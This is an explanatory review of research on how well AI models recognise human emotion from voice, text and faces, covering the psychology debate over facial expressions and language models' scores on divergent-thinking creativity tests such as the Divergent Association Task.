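These scores don't rank the companies fairly, because the models from OpenAI and xAI were tested without sound, and sound helps. CogEmo-MoE, a small model that Li, He and colleagues built for the task, scored 62.7% without sound and 71.4% with it. It also had more chance than the other models to learn how the labellers judge emotions, because it was trained on about 38,500 examples from the same labelling process as the test. Macro-F1 was lower than accuracy for every model, which suggests they all did worse on the less common emotions.

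CogEmo-Bench also measures how closely a model's explanation matches the approved one, for example on who is to blame for an event and whether the person can cope with it. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the general-purpose models on explanations, at 56.3 out of 100, but it was much less accurate at naming the emotion than Qwen3-Omni, which scored 46.1 on explanations. Better explanations therefore don't guarantee that a model will name emotions more accurately.

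### Does the model hear the tone or read the transcript?

A model can often recognise a speaker's emotion from the words alone. An extreme case is eNTERFACE'05, an acted set whose sentences were written to express particular emotions. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the emotions perfectly from the transcripts, and that GPT-5.2 was 83% accurate on them without special training. A high score on such a set therefore does not show that a model can recognise emotion in a voice.

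To separate the two abilities, researchers use speech whose words and tone disagree. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark called LISTEN from four kinds of recording:

- neutral words in an emotional tone
- words and tone that match
- words and tone that conflict, as in sarcasm
- sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs

The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall average. The third column is the expected score of a random guesser who picks each emotion as often as Gemini did. The last column is the score for always giving the most common answer.

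| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guesser with Gemini's habits | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, sound only | 34.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Neutral words, sound and transcript | 41.7 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| Matching, sound only | 37.6 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| Conflicting, sound only | 36.9 | 22.5 | 39.0 |
| Sounds without words | 15.7 | 9.3 | 32.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked up some of the tone, since it scored far above chance when the words were neutral, but it scored only slightly above chance on laughs and sighs. It is hard to judge how far behind people it was, because people find voices difficult too. People averaged only 45% on the meaningless sentences that Piterman and colleagues used, although those were different clips with different answer options.

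Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, showed the clearest sign of relying on the words instead of the voice. On neutral sentences spoken in an emotional tone, its accuracy was 34.0% with the audio alone and 19.8% when it also got the transcript. The transcript added no information to the recording, but it made the model rely less on the voice.

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) tested six audio models on recordings paired with text that contradicted them, such as cheerful text with an angry voice or a transcript that describes a woman as a man. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of the conflicts, and in 86% when the researchers left out sarcasm.

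A model may ignore a speaker's voice because it fails to extract information from the audio, or because it extracts the information but gives more weight to the text. Banerjee and colleagues found signs of both. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 9.9% on emotion from sound alone, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so it could not use the tone at all in this test. In Qwen2-Audio-7B, they could recover the speaker's gender from the model's internal signals with 100% accuracy. When they blocked its middle layers from accessing the misleading text while it wrote an answer, it followed the text 38% of the time instead of 100%.

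So in at least one model, information about the voice is present but the text overrides it. However, gender is much easier to hear than emotion, and this experiment does not show that Qwen2-Audio-7B also detected the tone. The blocking worked only when the model wrote freely. In multiple-choice questions, the format of most benchmarks, blocking a direct route from the text to the answer had no effect.

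Other researchers found the same preference for text when the conflict was about which words a person had spoken. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that four leading audio models, tested in eight languages, tended to follow the text even when told to follow the audio. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, concluded that text suppresses audio information that is still intact inside the models. They reduced the problem by feeding audio signals from later layers back into earlier ones. When Banerjee and colleagues tried this repair on 300 items about spoken words, it changed 26 answers, 14 for the better and 12 for the worse. They used different synthetic voices, so their result does not refute the original one, but it suggests that the repair is fragile.

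Real speakers' words and tone rarely conflict as sharply as they do in these test items, so Jing and Laban measured the mismatch in existing recordings. They estimated the pleasantness, intensity and dominance of the words and of the tone, then calculated the distance between the two. This distance correlated at 0.65 with human judgements of mismatch. They tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 on eNTERFACE'05, scenes from the television series *Friends*, and unscripted opinion videos.

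The OpenAI model did use the voice on the acted sentences. With a detailed prompt, it was 81% accurate on transcripts and 91% accurate when it also heard the recording. It scored 94% when words and tone agreed and 85% when they did not. On *Friends*, hearing the recording lowered its accuracy from 61% to 54% with the same prompt. In all three sets, its odds of an error rose by 15% to 25% for each standard deviation of mismatch. This effect is clear only for OpenAI's model. Results for the Qwen and GLM models on *Friends* and the opinion videos were compatible with no effect.

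People also struggle to ignore either the words or the tone. But Jing and Laban cite earlier research in which the tone often outweighs the words for human listeners, whereas most of these models give more weight to the words. A system that relies mainly on the transcript would miss distress that only the voice reveals.

### Does AI match human accuracy?

Schlegel and colleagues state in their introduction that software can now recognise emotion from video, sound or text "on par with human-level accuracy, even with naturalistic stimuli". The low scores above would be surprising if that were true.

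Their only source for the sentence is a magazine article, *The age of artificial emotional intelligence* by Schuller and Schuller (2018), which makes a weaker claim. It describes human parity as "partially met or about to be met", including in realistic conditions, and refers readers to benchmarks and competitions without giving scores for people or machines. Both authors worked at audEERING, a company that specialises in recognising emotion from audio, and Björn Schuller had helped to organise some of the competitions.

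The more recent results do not directly refute the 2018 claim, which was about specialised systems trained and tested on the same kind of recordings, whereas most of the results above come from general-purpose models. Specialised systems can still do better on familiar material, as CogEmo-MoE did.

A proper test of the claim would compare a specialised system with individual people on natural recordings, using labels that those people had not helped to set. None of the benchmarks above does this. The comparisons that include people used photographs or actors. For example, GPT-4o beat the average person at reading eyes, and Gemini Pro 2 matched people on voices but not on gestures. These results are some evidence of parity on posed or acted material, but the source that Schlegel and colleagues cite does not support their statement about natural recordings.

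Even if a system performed as well as people on natural speech, this might be a modest achievement. Annotators agree so little on MSP-Podcast that a system could do as well as a typical annotator and still often disagree with the majority.

### Errors by culture, age and skin colour

An average score can hide large differences between groups of people. For example, a model that is 62% accurate on younger adults and 42% accurate on older ones averages 60% if older people appear in a tenth of the clips. The main scores for the benchmarks above are averages over everyone in the recordings, so they don't show these differences.

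The only direct evidence on skin colour among the results described so far is that GPT-4o was more accurate on the eyes of White people. That result comes from one model in 2024 and from photographs of eyes, so it may not hold for newer models or for video.

None of these studies measured errors by age, and many of the recordings would be unsuitable for doing so. *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts* describes MuSE, which has 28 college students, and MSP-Improv, which has 12 speakers. eNTERFACE'05 has 43 speakers. With so few people, researchers could not tell whether a system made more errors on an age group or just on a few individuals.

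Evidence on culture is also thin. The benchmarks cover several countries, including Chinese television, American comedy and Vietnamese speech, but each has its own clips, categories and scoring, so a lower score on one could reflect a harder test. Models do seem to rely more on text than on voice in languages other than English. Besides the results in eight languages, Banerjee and colleagues cite a Persian benchmark on which models did better with text than with audio.

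The labels may be biased, because people from different cultures show emotions differently. If most annotators misread a speaker from another culture, the majority label will be wrong, and a model that reads the speaker correctly will be marked wrong. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' study of social media posts, onlookers did only slightly better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, but all the people who wrote the posts lived in the United States, and the differences between countries may be larger.

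## Whether an expression shows what a person feels

A model scores well on most of the benchmarks above by agreeing with the majority of onlookers. Its answers are a good guide to what people feel only if their faces and voices reliably show it. Psychologists have argued about this for a century, and their two main theories imply different limits on how well any person or machine can read emotion from a face.

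### Two theories of expression

Basic emotion theory, associated with Paul Ekman, holds that people everywhere make and recognise characteristic expressions of a few emotions because these expressions evolved. Most supporters no longer think every angry person looks the same. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes the current version of the theory, in which each emotion has a typical expression, or prototype, and real expressions vary around it. The prototype for anger is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, and an angry person may add a movement or leave one out. If someone smiles in anger, supporters usually attribute the smile to a separate process, such as politeness or an effort to hide the feeling.

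Constructionist theory holds that the brain assembles each episode of emotion as it happens, using the situation, the state of the body and past experience. Its best-known advocate is Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. On this view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes with no underlying prototype. An angry person may scowl, laugh or keep a straight face, depending on what helps at that moment.

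Both sides accept that expressions vary and that context matters, but they disagree about how much expressions vary and why. If emotions have prototypical expressions, a machine that learns them can recognize strangers' emotions anywhere, and context only refines its reading. If not, the machine also needs information about the situation, and perhaps about the person.

### Evidence for shared expressions

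The best-known support for basic emotion theory comes from experiments in which people look at a photograph of a posed expression and pick an emotion from a short list. *What's Real?* (Barrett and Theriault, 2025) describes an analysis that pooled about 100 such studies. The 22,000 participants from 20 countries labelled scowls as anger more often than chance.

Agreement is also high in absolute terms. Barrett (2022) reports in *Context Reconsidered* that Western participants chose the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people from cultures less similar to the United States chose it 72% of the time. Guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time. Some people in small, remote societies have also matched faces to emotion words more often than they would by chance.

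More recent research uses natural video. Lindquist (2022) describes a study that used machine learning to classify recurring facial expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, during events such as weddings. Barrett quotes Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who conclude from such research that more than 25 varieties of emotional experience have distinct expressions.

### Evidence that expressions vary

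Barrett argues that the photograph experiments partly create the agreement they report. Someone who has to choose among six emotions cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". When researchers let people answer freely, some see a scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone.

Participants can also learn the expected answers during an experiment. In one test, people from the United States and China, and Hadza hunter-gatherers from Tanzania, matched sounds to emotion categories that their own languages do not name. The researchers had invented the sounds, so participants could not have known their meaning beforehand. They did about as well as people in remote societies had done with supposedly universal sounds. The method can therefore produce an appearance of universality, although this does not prove that it produced all of the earlier agreement.

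Recognition experiments also don't measure how often people make these faces when they feel the emotion. Barrett writes in Scientific American that people in urban cultures scowl, fully or partly, about 35% of the time when they are angry. That figure comes from analyses that pooled studies of facial movement during emotion. People also scowl for reasons other than anger.

Suppose a machine detects scowls perfectly and reports anger at every one. If people are angry in 100 of 1,000 recorded moments and scowl in 35 of those, the machine would miss the other 65. If people also scowl in 10% of the 900 moments when they aren't angry, because they are concentrating or confused, 90 of the machine's 125 reports of anger (72%) would be wrong.

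Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues found that professional actors' faces also differed considerably, even when the scenarios they were responding to had similar emotional meaning. The study used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a woman confronting the lover who has rejected her as he leaves a restaurant with his wife. Barrett, a co-author, counts 180 actors and more than 600 scenarios. The actors were posing, so the photographs are evidence of what skilled people think an emotion can look like, not of what their own faces do when they feel it.

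### How strong the link is

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of Ekman's six emotions. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its predicted expression was 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The reported intensity of an emotion had an average correlation of 0.30 with the intensity of its predicted expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions, but other researchers interpret the same numbers differently.

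*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that they left out some relevant studies, including some that followed the same person through several emotions, and argues that adding these would strengthen the link.

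The critics are right that the link between expression and feeling is real and large by the standards of psychology, but it is still a weak basis for judging what one person feels. Suppose an observer guesses whether someone feels an emotion more strongly than is typical by looking at whether their face shows it more strongly than is typical. If both strengths follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.30 makes the guess right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Better evidence from the omitted studies might raise that figure, but probably not enough to make single judgements reliable.

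People act on such judgements anyway. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news story, reports that a Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and avoidance of eye contact showed guilt. Barrett and her colleagues' conclusion that a face cannot establish feeling or guilt helped stop the execution in 2022, but an appeals court refused to overturn the conviction in 2026.

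### Why machine learning has not settled the argument

*AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) explains that scientists hoped AI would resolve the dispute because a computer can examine far more faces than a psychologist can. In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and her colleagues examined machine learning studies from both sides of the dispute. According to InternetUA's summary, they found that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers built into them.

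Most emotion recognition models are supervised, meaning that they learn from labelled examples, so they can sort new faces only into the categories they were given. An unsupervised method groups the data without labels, so its groups do not have to match any list of emotions. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) asked whether supervised methods can discover emotion categories at all.

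Barrett had already made a detailed version of the argument in 2022, about the study of 6 million videos. English speakers in India first labelled 186,744 short clips. The researchers then dropped a third of the emotion labels, some because the network predicted them badly, and the network applied the remaining 16 categories to videos from around the world. The finding that 16 types of expression recur worldwide is therefore partly a result of giving the network 16 types to look for. Nobody could check whether the people in the videos felt those emotions.

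Despite this objection, a pattern that appeared at similar events in many countries would still need explaining, because the labels determine which expressions a network can find but not where it finds them. However, the labels may explain some of the pattern. The people who labelled the clips could see the whole scene, and seeing a wedding may have influenced which emotion they saw in a guest's face.

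Analysts' assumptions can change results from the same data. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a study that had linked 34 emotion categories to patterns of brain activity. They assumed much less about how the data would vary, and found large differences between individuals but not the original links. Barrett was a co-author and her theory predicted this result, so the reanalysis also shows how hard it is to be neutral in this debate.

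The 2026 paper's proposed remedy for both camps is to test the same varied data under each theory and include voice, words and context. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) adds that a single label for a whole utterance hides changes of emotion within it, so better data would also need finer labels.

### Checking against what people say they feel

Researchers can avoid part of the argument by taking the correct answer from a source other than onlookers, such as the person's own report. Empathic accuracy is psychologists' term for how closely an observer's judgement of someone's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports.

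Telkom University's *visual language models train robots to read human emotions* (2026), a reposted news story, describes an experiment in which a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, judged the emotions of people working with a robot. Its answers were similar to those of volunteers who watched from outside, but its accuracy dropped significantly when researchers compared its answers with what the participants reported feeling.

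The story doesn't report how well the volunteers' judgments matched the same self-reports. The model judged much as they did, so they probably missed many of the same feelings. If so, part of the error came from what the participants expressed. Li, Zhou and colleagues' study of social media posts similarly found that neither people nor LLMs matched the writers' own labels well.

Self-reports can be wrong too. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that a multimodal AI model captured how the brain organises emotions more accurately than people's self-reports did. That result concerns how emotions relate to each other in general, so it does not show that a model can identify what a particular person is feeling more accurately than that person can.

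### Checking against the event

An expression can also be checked against the event that caused it. A Cornell University team led by doctoral student Maria Teresa Parreira did this in a study presented at HRI 2026, a human-robot interaction conference in Edinburgh. RobotToday's *Robots learn to anticipate chaos* describes the aim as robots that can interpret facial expressions and anticipate what people need. People who walk into a room can often tell from the faces of those already there that something is wrong, and the researchers wanted to know whether AI models could do the same.

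Researchers showed vision-language models short videos of tense scenes, including a toddler carrying an overfull cup of coffee and a humanoid robot trying to jump over road blocks, and asked them to predict whether each scene would end well or badly. According to Rambler's Russian news report *Исследование показало слабое место современных моделей ИИ*, the best open model, which anyone can download, was right 70% of the time. The best commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, were right about 63% of the time, roughly the human level.

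The researchers then showed the models only the faces of people watching the scenes. Accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%. If good and bad endings were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, so the models learned almost nothing from the faces. Some models gave the same answer for every video.

Rambler's report says that ordinary people do much better at this task, but its only human score is for people watching the scenes themselves. Without a human score for the same face clips, the size of the gap is unknown and may be smaller than the report implies. If the clips showed viewers before the ending, a face could reveal only what the viewer expected to happen. Those expectations are right about 63% of the time, so even someone who read one face at a time perfectly would score only about 63%. If the clips included reactions to the ending, the limit would be higher.

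Viewers' expectations are also difficult to read. In an earlier experiment, 30 people watched similar scenes and said how they thought each would end. Models trained on recordings of their reactions predicted those answers with only about 50% to 60% accuracy. The models did notably better when the researchers left out people who had barely reacted. Some faces show little, and a better model cannot recover information that the recordings don't contain.

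Specialised systems have detected robots' mistakes from people's reactions, with their answers checked against whether the robot had made a mistake. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, fitted participants with a neck-mounted camera that films the face from below the chin. A model trained on these recordings detected robot errors better than models that used ordinary video or OpenFace, a standard program for tracking facial movements. It generalised especially well to new recordings of people it had trained on. The models in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also worked across different interactions with the same person, but the researchers did not test them on new people.

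These results fit the constructionist view that people differ in how they react. They also suggest that a machine can read a familiar face better than an unfamiliar one. The Cornell models had no examples of how the people they were assessing usually look.

### People and machines with the same information

Giving people and machines different amounts of information helps to separate the limits of the signal from the limits of the machine. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) tested whether observers could predict, from a service robot's point of view, that a person was about to interact with it. The task concerns intention, not emotion, but it also depends on nonverbal cues, and the person's next action shows whether the prediction was right.

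When shown only a person's pose, human observers scored 8 F1 points (out of 100) higher than small models trained for the task. With the full video, people did substantially better and scored 20 points higher than leading vision-language models. People gained more from the extra information than the models did, so much of the models' shortfall on full video was due to the models themselves. The comparison is inexact because the vision-language models, unlike the pose models, were general-purpose.

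Earlier comparisons used faces alone. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight programs and human observers on 937 videos of the six basic emotions. The programs were right 48% to 62% of the time, and people did better. The two best programs came close to people on posed expressions, but the programs did worse on spontaneous ones. *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2021) found that one program did better than people on posed faces and matched them on spontaneous ones, though both did worse on the spontaneous faces.

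Those programs mostly looked for typical facial patterns, an approach that works best when the person is acting. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) note in *The emotion–facial expression link* that the developers of several such tools assumed that expressions match feelings. The Brighter Side of News' *New webcam-based AI system reads and responds to human facial expressions* describes research at Tallinn University in which 60 people were recorded reacting to videos of other people's faces. Three analysis programs gave conflicting results about the emotions in these reactions, although the participants said their responses felt genuine. At least some of the error must come from the programs, because they all analyzed the same faces.

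Newer multimodal models can use the whole scene. In Barrett's example, a close-up shows a woman who appears to be screaming in terror, but the full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A model that recognises the tennis court and the victory is much more likely to name the emotion correctly than one that sees only the face. It may do so without interpreting the face at all, which would fit the Cornell models' success on scenes and failure on faces.

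### How much of the shortfall lies in the machine

When current systems see only a face, they probably fall short of a perfect score mostly because the face gives too little information. In the Cornell test, the best model scored 46 points below perfect. If viewers' faces could show only what the viewers expected, no person or system could have gained about 37 of those points, and the model was responsible for at most 9. This split is a rough estimate, and the model would be responsible for more of the gap if the clips showed reactions to the ending.

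The machine accounts for more of the gap when context is available, as in the service robot test. People use the setting, the sequence of events and what they know about a person, and the vision-language models in that test used such information less well. This part of the gap should be easier to close than the part that comes from the face, because the information is already in the video. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old by December 2026, so the Cornell scores may understate what current systems can do.

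Machines may also be able to use signals that people cannot see. Meyer's *Our ears reveal our feelings* describes research at Saarland University in which electrodes recorded the activity of tiny ear muscles while people watched film clips. The muscles became more active as participants' ratings of their own arousal rose, whether the clip was pleasant or unpleasant. FaceReader's arousal scores did not match what people reported, so an ear sensor could add information that a camera misses. However, this signal alone could not distinguish delight from horror, and measuring it requires people to wear electrodes.

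## Creativity tests taken by language models

Researchers can check whether someone has read an emotion correctly by asking the person who felt it or by looking at the event that caused it. Creativity has no such check, because a question with one right answer doesn't allow original answers. Psychologists therefore mostly test divergent thinking, by asking for many ideas and scoring how numerous, varied or unusual they are. On most of these tests, which were designed for people, LLMs now score higher than the average person but lower than the best people.

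### How the tests work

In the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), test-takers usually have a few minutes to list as many unusual uses as they can for an object such as a brick. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, describe four scores that researchers can give the list:

- Fluency is the number of uses.
- Flexibility is the number of different kinds of use. Someone who suggests building a wall, a house and a chimney has listed three uses of one kind.
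- Originality is how rare the uses are among everybody's answers.
- Elaboration is the amount of detail.

People who list more uses also tend to score higher on originality, so a test-taker can improve an originality score partly by writing more. LLMs easily write long answers, which makes several of the results below harder to interpret.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking include a wider range of tasks. In the verbal part, test-takers do tasks such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event. In the figural part, they turn an unfinished drawing into a picture. Human raters score the answers. Haase and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 scored in the top 1% on these tests for originality and fluency.

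The Divergent Association Task (DAT) needs no raters. A program calculates the score from the test-taker's ten nouns in three steps:

1. It keeps the first seven valid words. A valid word is a correctly spelled, single English noun that is not a name. The other three words are spares in case of mistakes.
2. It represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, derived from the contexts in which the word appears in a large collection of text. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts are close together.
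3. It averages the distances between all pairs of words and multiplies by 100. Seven words make 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs.

Suppose someone lists only three words, "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane", and the distances between them are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the score is 80. A full list has 21 distances, so if one pair of similar words lowers a distance from 0.8 to 0.2, the score drops by only about 3 points.

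The DAT score has a theoretical maximum of 200, and Nakajima and colleagues give 60 to 110 as the usual range. Zhuo and colleagues calculate the score from all ten words, which make 45 pairs, so their human average of 80.86 is not exactly comparable with scores from the standard method.

All three tests measure only part of creativity. Haase and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures related to creativity. That was higher than for any other personal characteristic in the analysis, but divergent thinking still accounted for only about 7% of the variation in those measures. Creative work also involves choosing a good problem, recognising the best idea and improving it, and the tests require little of this.

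### Average scores on lists of ideas

In an early comparison, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) gave GPT-4 and 151 people the AUT, the DAT and a task about the consequences of unlikely events. GPT-4 did better on all three, and its answers were more original and detailed even after the researchers controlled for the number of answers.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed research from January 2018 to June 2026 and found that LLMs beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical model answer would score above 69% of people at the low end of that range and above more than 99% at the high end. With estimates that far apart, the choice of model, task and scoring method must matter a great deal.

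Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in February and March 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek. On the AUT, every model scored higher on average than the average person, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini did best. One model's answers to the same prompt could range from below average to original, so a researcher who collects only one answer per model may overestimate or underestimate that model's creativity.

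Longer answers explain at least some of the models' lead. In *Q&A*, written for Penn State, McAuliffe (2026) describes an experiment in which 68 pairs of people had more varied ideas than 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The AI's ideas seemed more original, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Its ideas averaged about 13 words, compared with three for people's.

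### The two largest comparisons

The DAT avoids the problem of length because every test-taker gives single words and the program scores the same number from each. It also takes little effort to score, so researchers have used it for the two largest comparisons of people and LLMs.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested the larger human sample, of 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored above 72% of them but below the average of the top half. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports that the models fell further behind the top quarter of people, and further still behind the top tenth. Nakajima and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, also beat the average person.

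GPT-4 got its best score at the highest of three temperatures. An LLM writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, from candidates with different probabilities, and temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. A higher temperature suits a test that rewards unexpected words, but the model also makes more mistakes. When Nakajima and colleagues gave GPT-4 a similar test at a high temperature, 12.6% of its answers were invalid. In their tests, a higher temperature also lowered the DAT scores of some models.

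Shen and Uzzi (2026) worked with Dawei Wang of the University of Hong Kong on *Human versus Machine Creativity*, which compared answers from about 10,000 people from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia with about 200,000 answers from various LLMs. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that people and models both averaged about 79. The results were consistent across continents and AI platforms. Individual people scored from about 35 to 95, and the models from about 70 to 85.

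Shen attributes the equal averages to LLMs learning from human text, which should make them score the same as people on average. This explanation is too simple, because the typical human writer is not trying to list unrelated words, and a model trained on millions of people's writing has a much larger vocabulary than any one of them. GPT-4's result in the other study also contradicts it. The averages may be equal by coincidence, because of which models the researchers chose and how they prompted them.

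Prompting may also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about the average. GPT-4's 85.6 was the best result from three settings, while Shen and Uzzi's average covers many models and prompts. Haase and colleagues, who used each model's default settings, found that GPT-4 did worse than in earlier studies.

Asking a model to be more creative does not reliably help. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, apparently an earlier version of Shen and Uzzi's study, reports that LLMs scored significantly lower on the DAT when told to take it as if they were Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs. Telling models to answer from the perspective of a particular demographic group also lowered their scores. When repeatedly told to think more creatively, the models produced fake solutions, which on a vocabulary test presumably means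 invented words.

### Equal averages with different peaks

Two groups can have the same average while one has many more exceptional members. Suppose people and models both average 79 on the DAT and their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 6 for people and 3 for models. The standard deviation for people is close to the 6.58 that Zhuo and colleagues measured. The one for models is an assumption that roughly fits the narrow range in Shen and Uzzi's study. The table shows the share of scores above three thresholds. Its last column gives models a higher average than people but keeps their standard deviation at 3.

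| Score above | People (average 79, standard deviation 6) | Models (average 79, standard deviation 3) | Models (average 82, standard deviation 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 85 | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 91 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.13% |

A score of 91 is two standard deviations above the average for people and four above the average for the models in the third column. About 2,300 out of 100,000 people would score higher than 91, compared with about three out of 100,000 model answers.

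The last column resembles what Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found for GPT-4. These models easily beat the average person, but people are about 17 times as likely to score above 91. Haase and colleagues found a similar pattern on the AUT. All 14 models had higher averages than people, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. If the models' answers had varied as much as people's, more than 10% of the models' answers would have reached that level.

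Scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) vary among people and among one model's answers for different reasons, so the two spreads are less directly comparable than they look. People's scores are quite stable when they retake the test, so most of the variation among them reflects lasting differences, and someone who scores 91 will probably score well next time. Much of the variation among a model's answers comes from chance in picking words, so a model that scores 91 once will probably do worse on its next attempt.

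However, a model can make many attempts at almost no cost. With an average of 82, about one answer in 740 would score above 91, so a user could get one by asking a few thousand times and keeping the best. This works for the DAT because a program can find the best list instantly. For a story or a business idea, a person has to pick the best of several thousand attempts, which takes time and skill.

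A score near 35, at the low end of the human range, requires a list of closely related words, so people who score this low probably misunderstood the instructions or did not try. Their scores lower the human average, so a typical person who makes an effort may score above 79. A comparison of averages would not show this.

### Repeated words

The DAT measures variety within a list but not between lists. A thousand people could each ask a model for ten unrelated words and get nearly identical lists that all score well.

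Wang and Shen drew 1,000 words at random from people's answers and 1,000 from the models' answers. On average, the people's words included 577 different ones and the models' included 181. HKU Bulletin gives variations on "cloud, apple, computer" as typical of the models' lists. These words are far apart in meaning, so a model could repeat one good combination indefinitely without losing a point.

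Neuroscience News reports that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave several creativity tasks to people and to a broad range of LLMs, and found repetitive answers across GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Comparing different models is a better test than repeatedly sampling one, because one person who took the same test a thousand times would also repeat words. Someone who wants more varied ideas may therefore gain little by switching from one company's model to another's.

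### Can a high score come without creativity?

Nakajima and colleagues found that random lists of nouns outscored every family of LLMs on the DAT. They also ran a comparison designed to involve no creativity. They tested 15 models, the newest from 2025. They gave each model either the standard instructions, to list words that were as different from each other as possible, or an alternative that only told it to maximise its DAT score. Most model families did better with the alternative, usually by a statistically significant margin.

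A model has to know what the DAT is to follow the alternative instructions. Psychologists published the test in 2021, and descriptions of it are probably in the models' training data. Knowing how a test is scored helps people too, but most people who take the DAT have never heard of it before. Still, it is debatable whether the alternative answers were uncreative, since the same models produced them with a clearer idea of the goal.

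The random lists had an advantage because the instructions to the models ruled out specialised vocabulary, while Nakajima and colleagues drew the random words from a large database without removing technical terms. The scoring method reduces the advantage of rare words but does not remove it, so part of the random lists' lead may come from words that the models were not allowed to use. The finding still shows that a high score does not require any creative process.

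Their solution, the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), adds a cue word. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words including "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The score has two parts:

- Novelty is the usual DAT score, the average distance between the words.
- Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue. For each word, it is 100 × (1 + the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the cue's), and the score is the average over the first seven valid words.

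To meet the minimum standard for appropriateness, a model's words must be closer to the cues than random words are, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. Models that pass are then ranked by novelty. Nakajima and colleagues used 539 cues, and every model passed.

Small, fast models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally ranked highest. Larger models such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose words that were closer to the cue but more like each other, which made their answers more appropriate but somewhat less novel. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that efforts to make models follow instructions and behave safely may also make them more predictable. They cite as evidence that raising the temperature increased novelty much less in several of the most heavily trained models than in the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that differences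 in design or training data could also explain it.

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers combined the novelty and appropriateness scores. Every model met the minimum standard for appropriateness, so the final ranking is by novelty alone. A model that barely stayed on topic would rank above one that stayed firmly on topic but used slightly less varied words. When the researchers plotted the two scores together, the models that no other model beat on both included small and large ones. It would be more accurate to say that small and large models make different trade-offs between novelty and appropriateness than to say that small models are more creative.

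Human answers could show which trade-off is better, but the researchers collected only 99 valid lists, from 11 people they knew. The small models were closer to these people in novelty. The large models followed the cue more strictly than people did. The sample is too small to settle the question, and people's novelty scores for the same cue hardly agreed.

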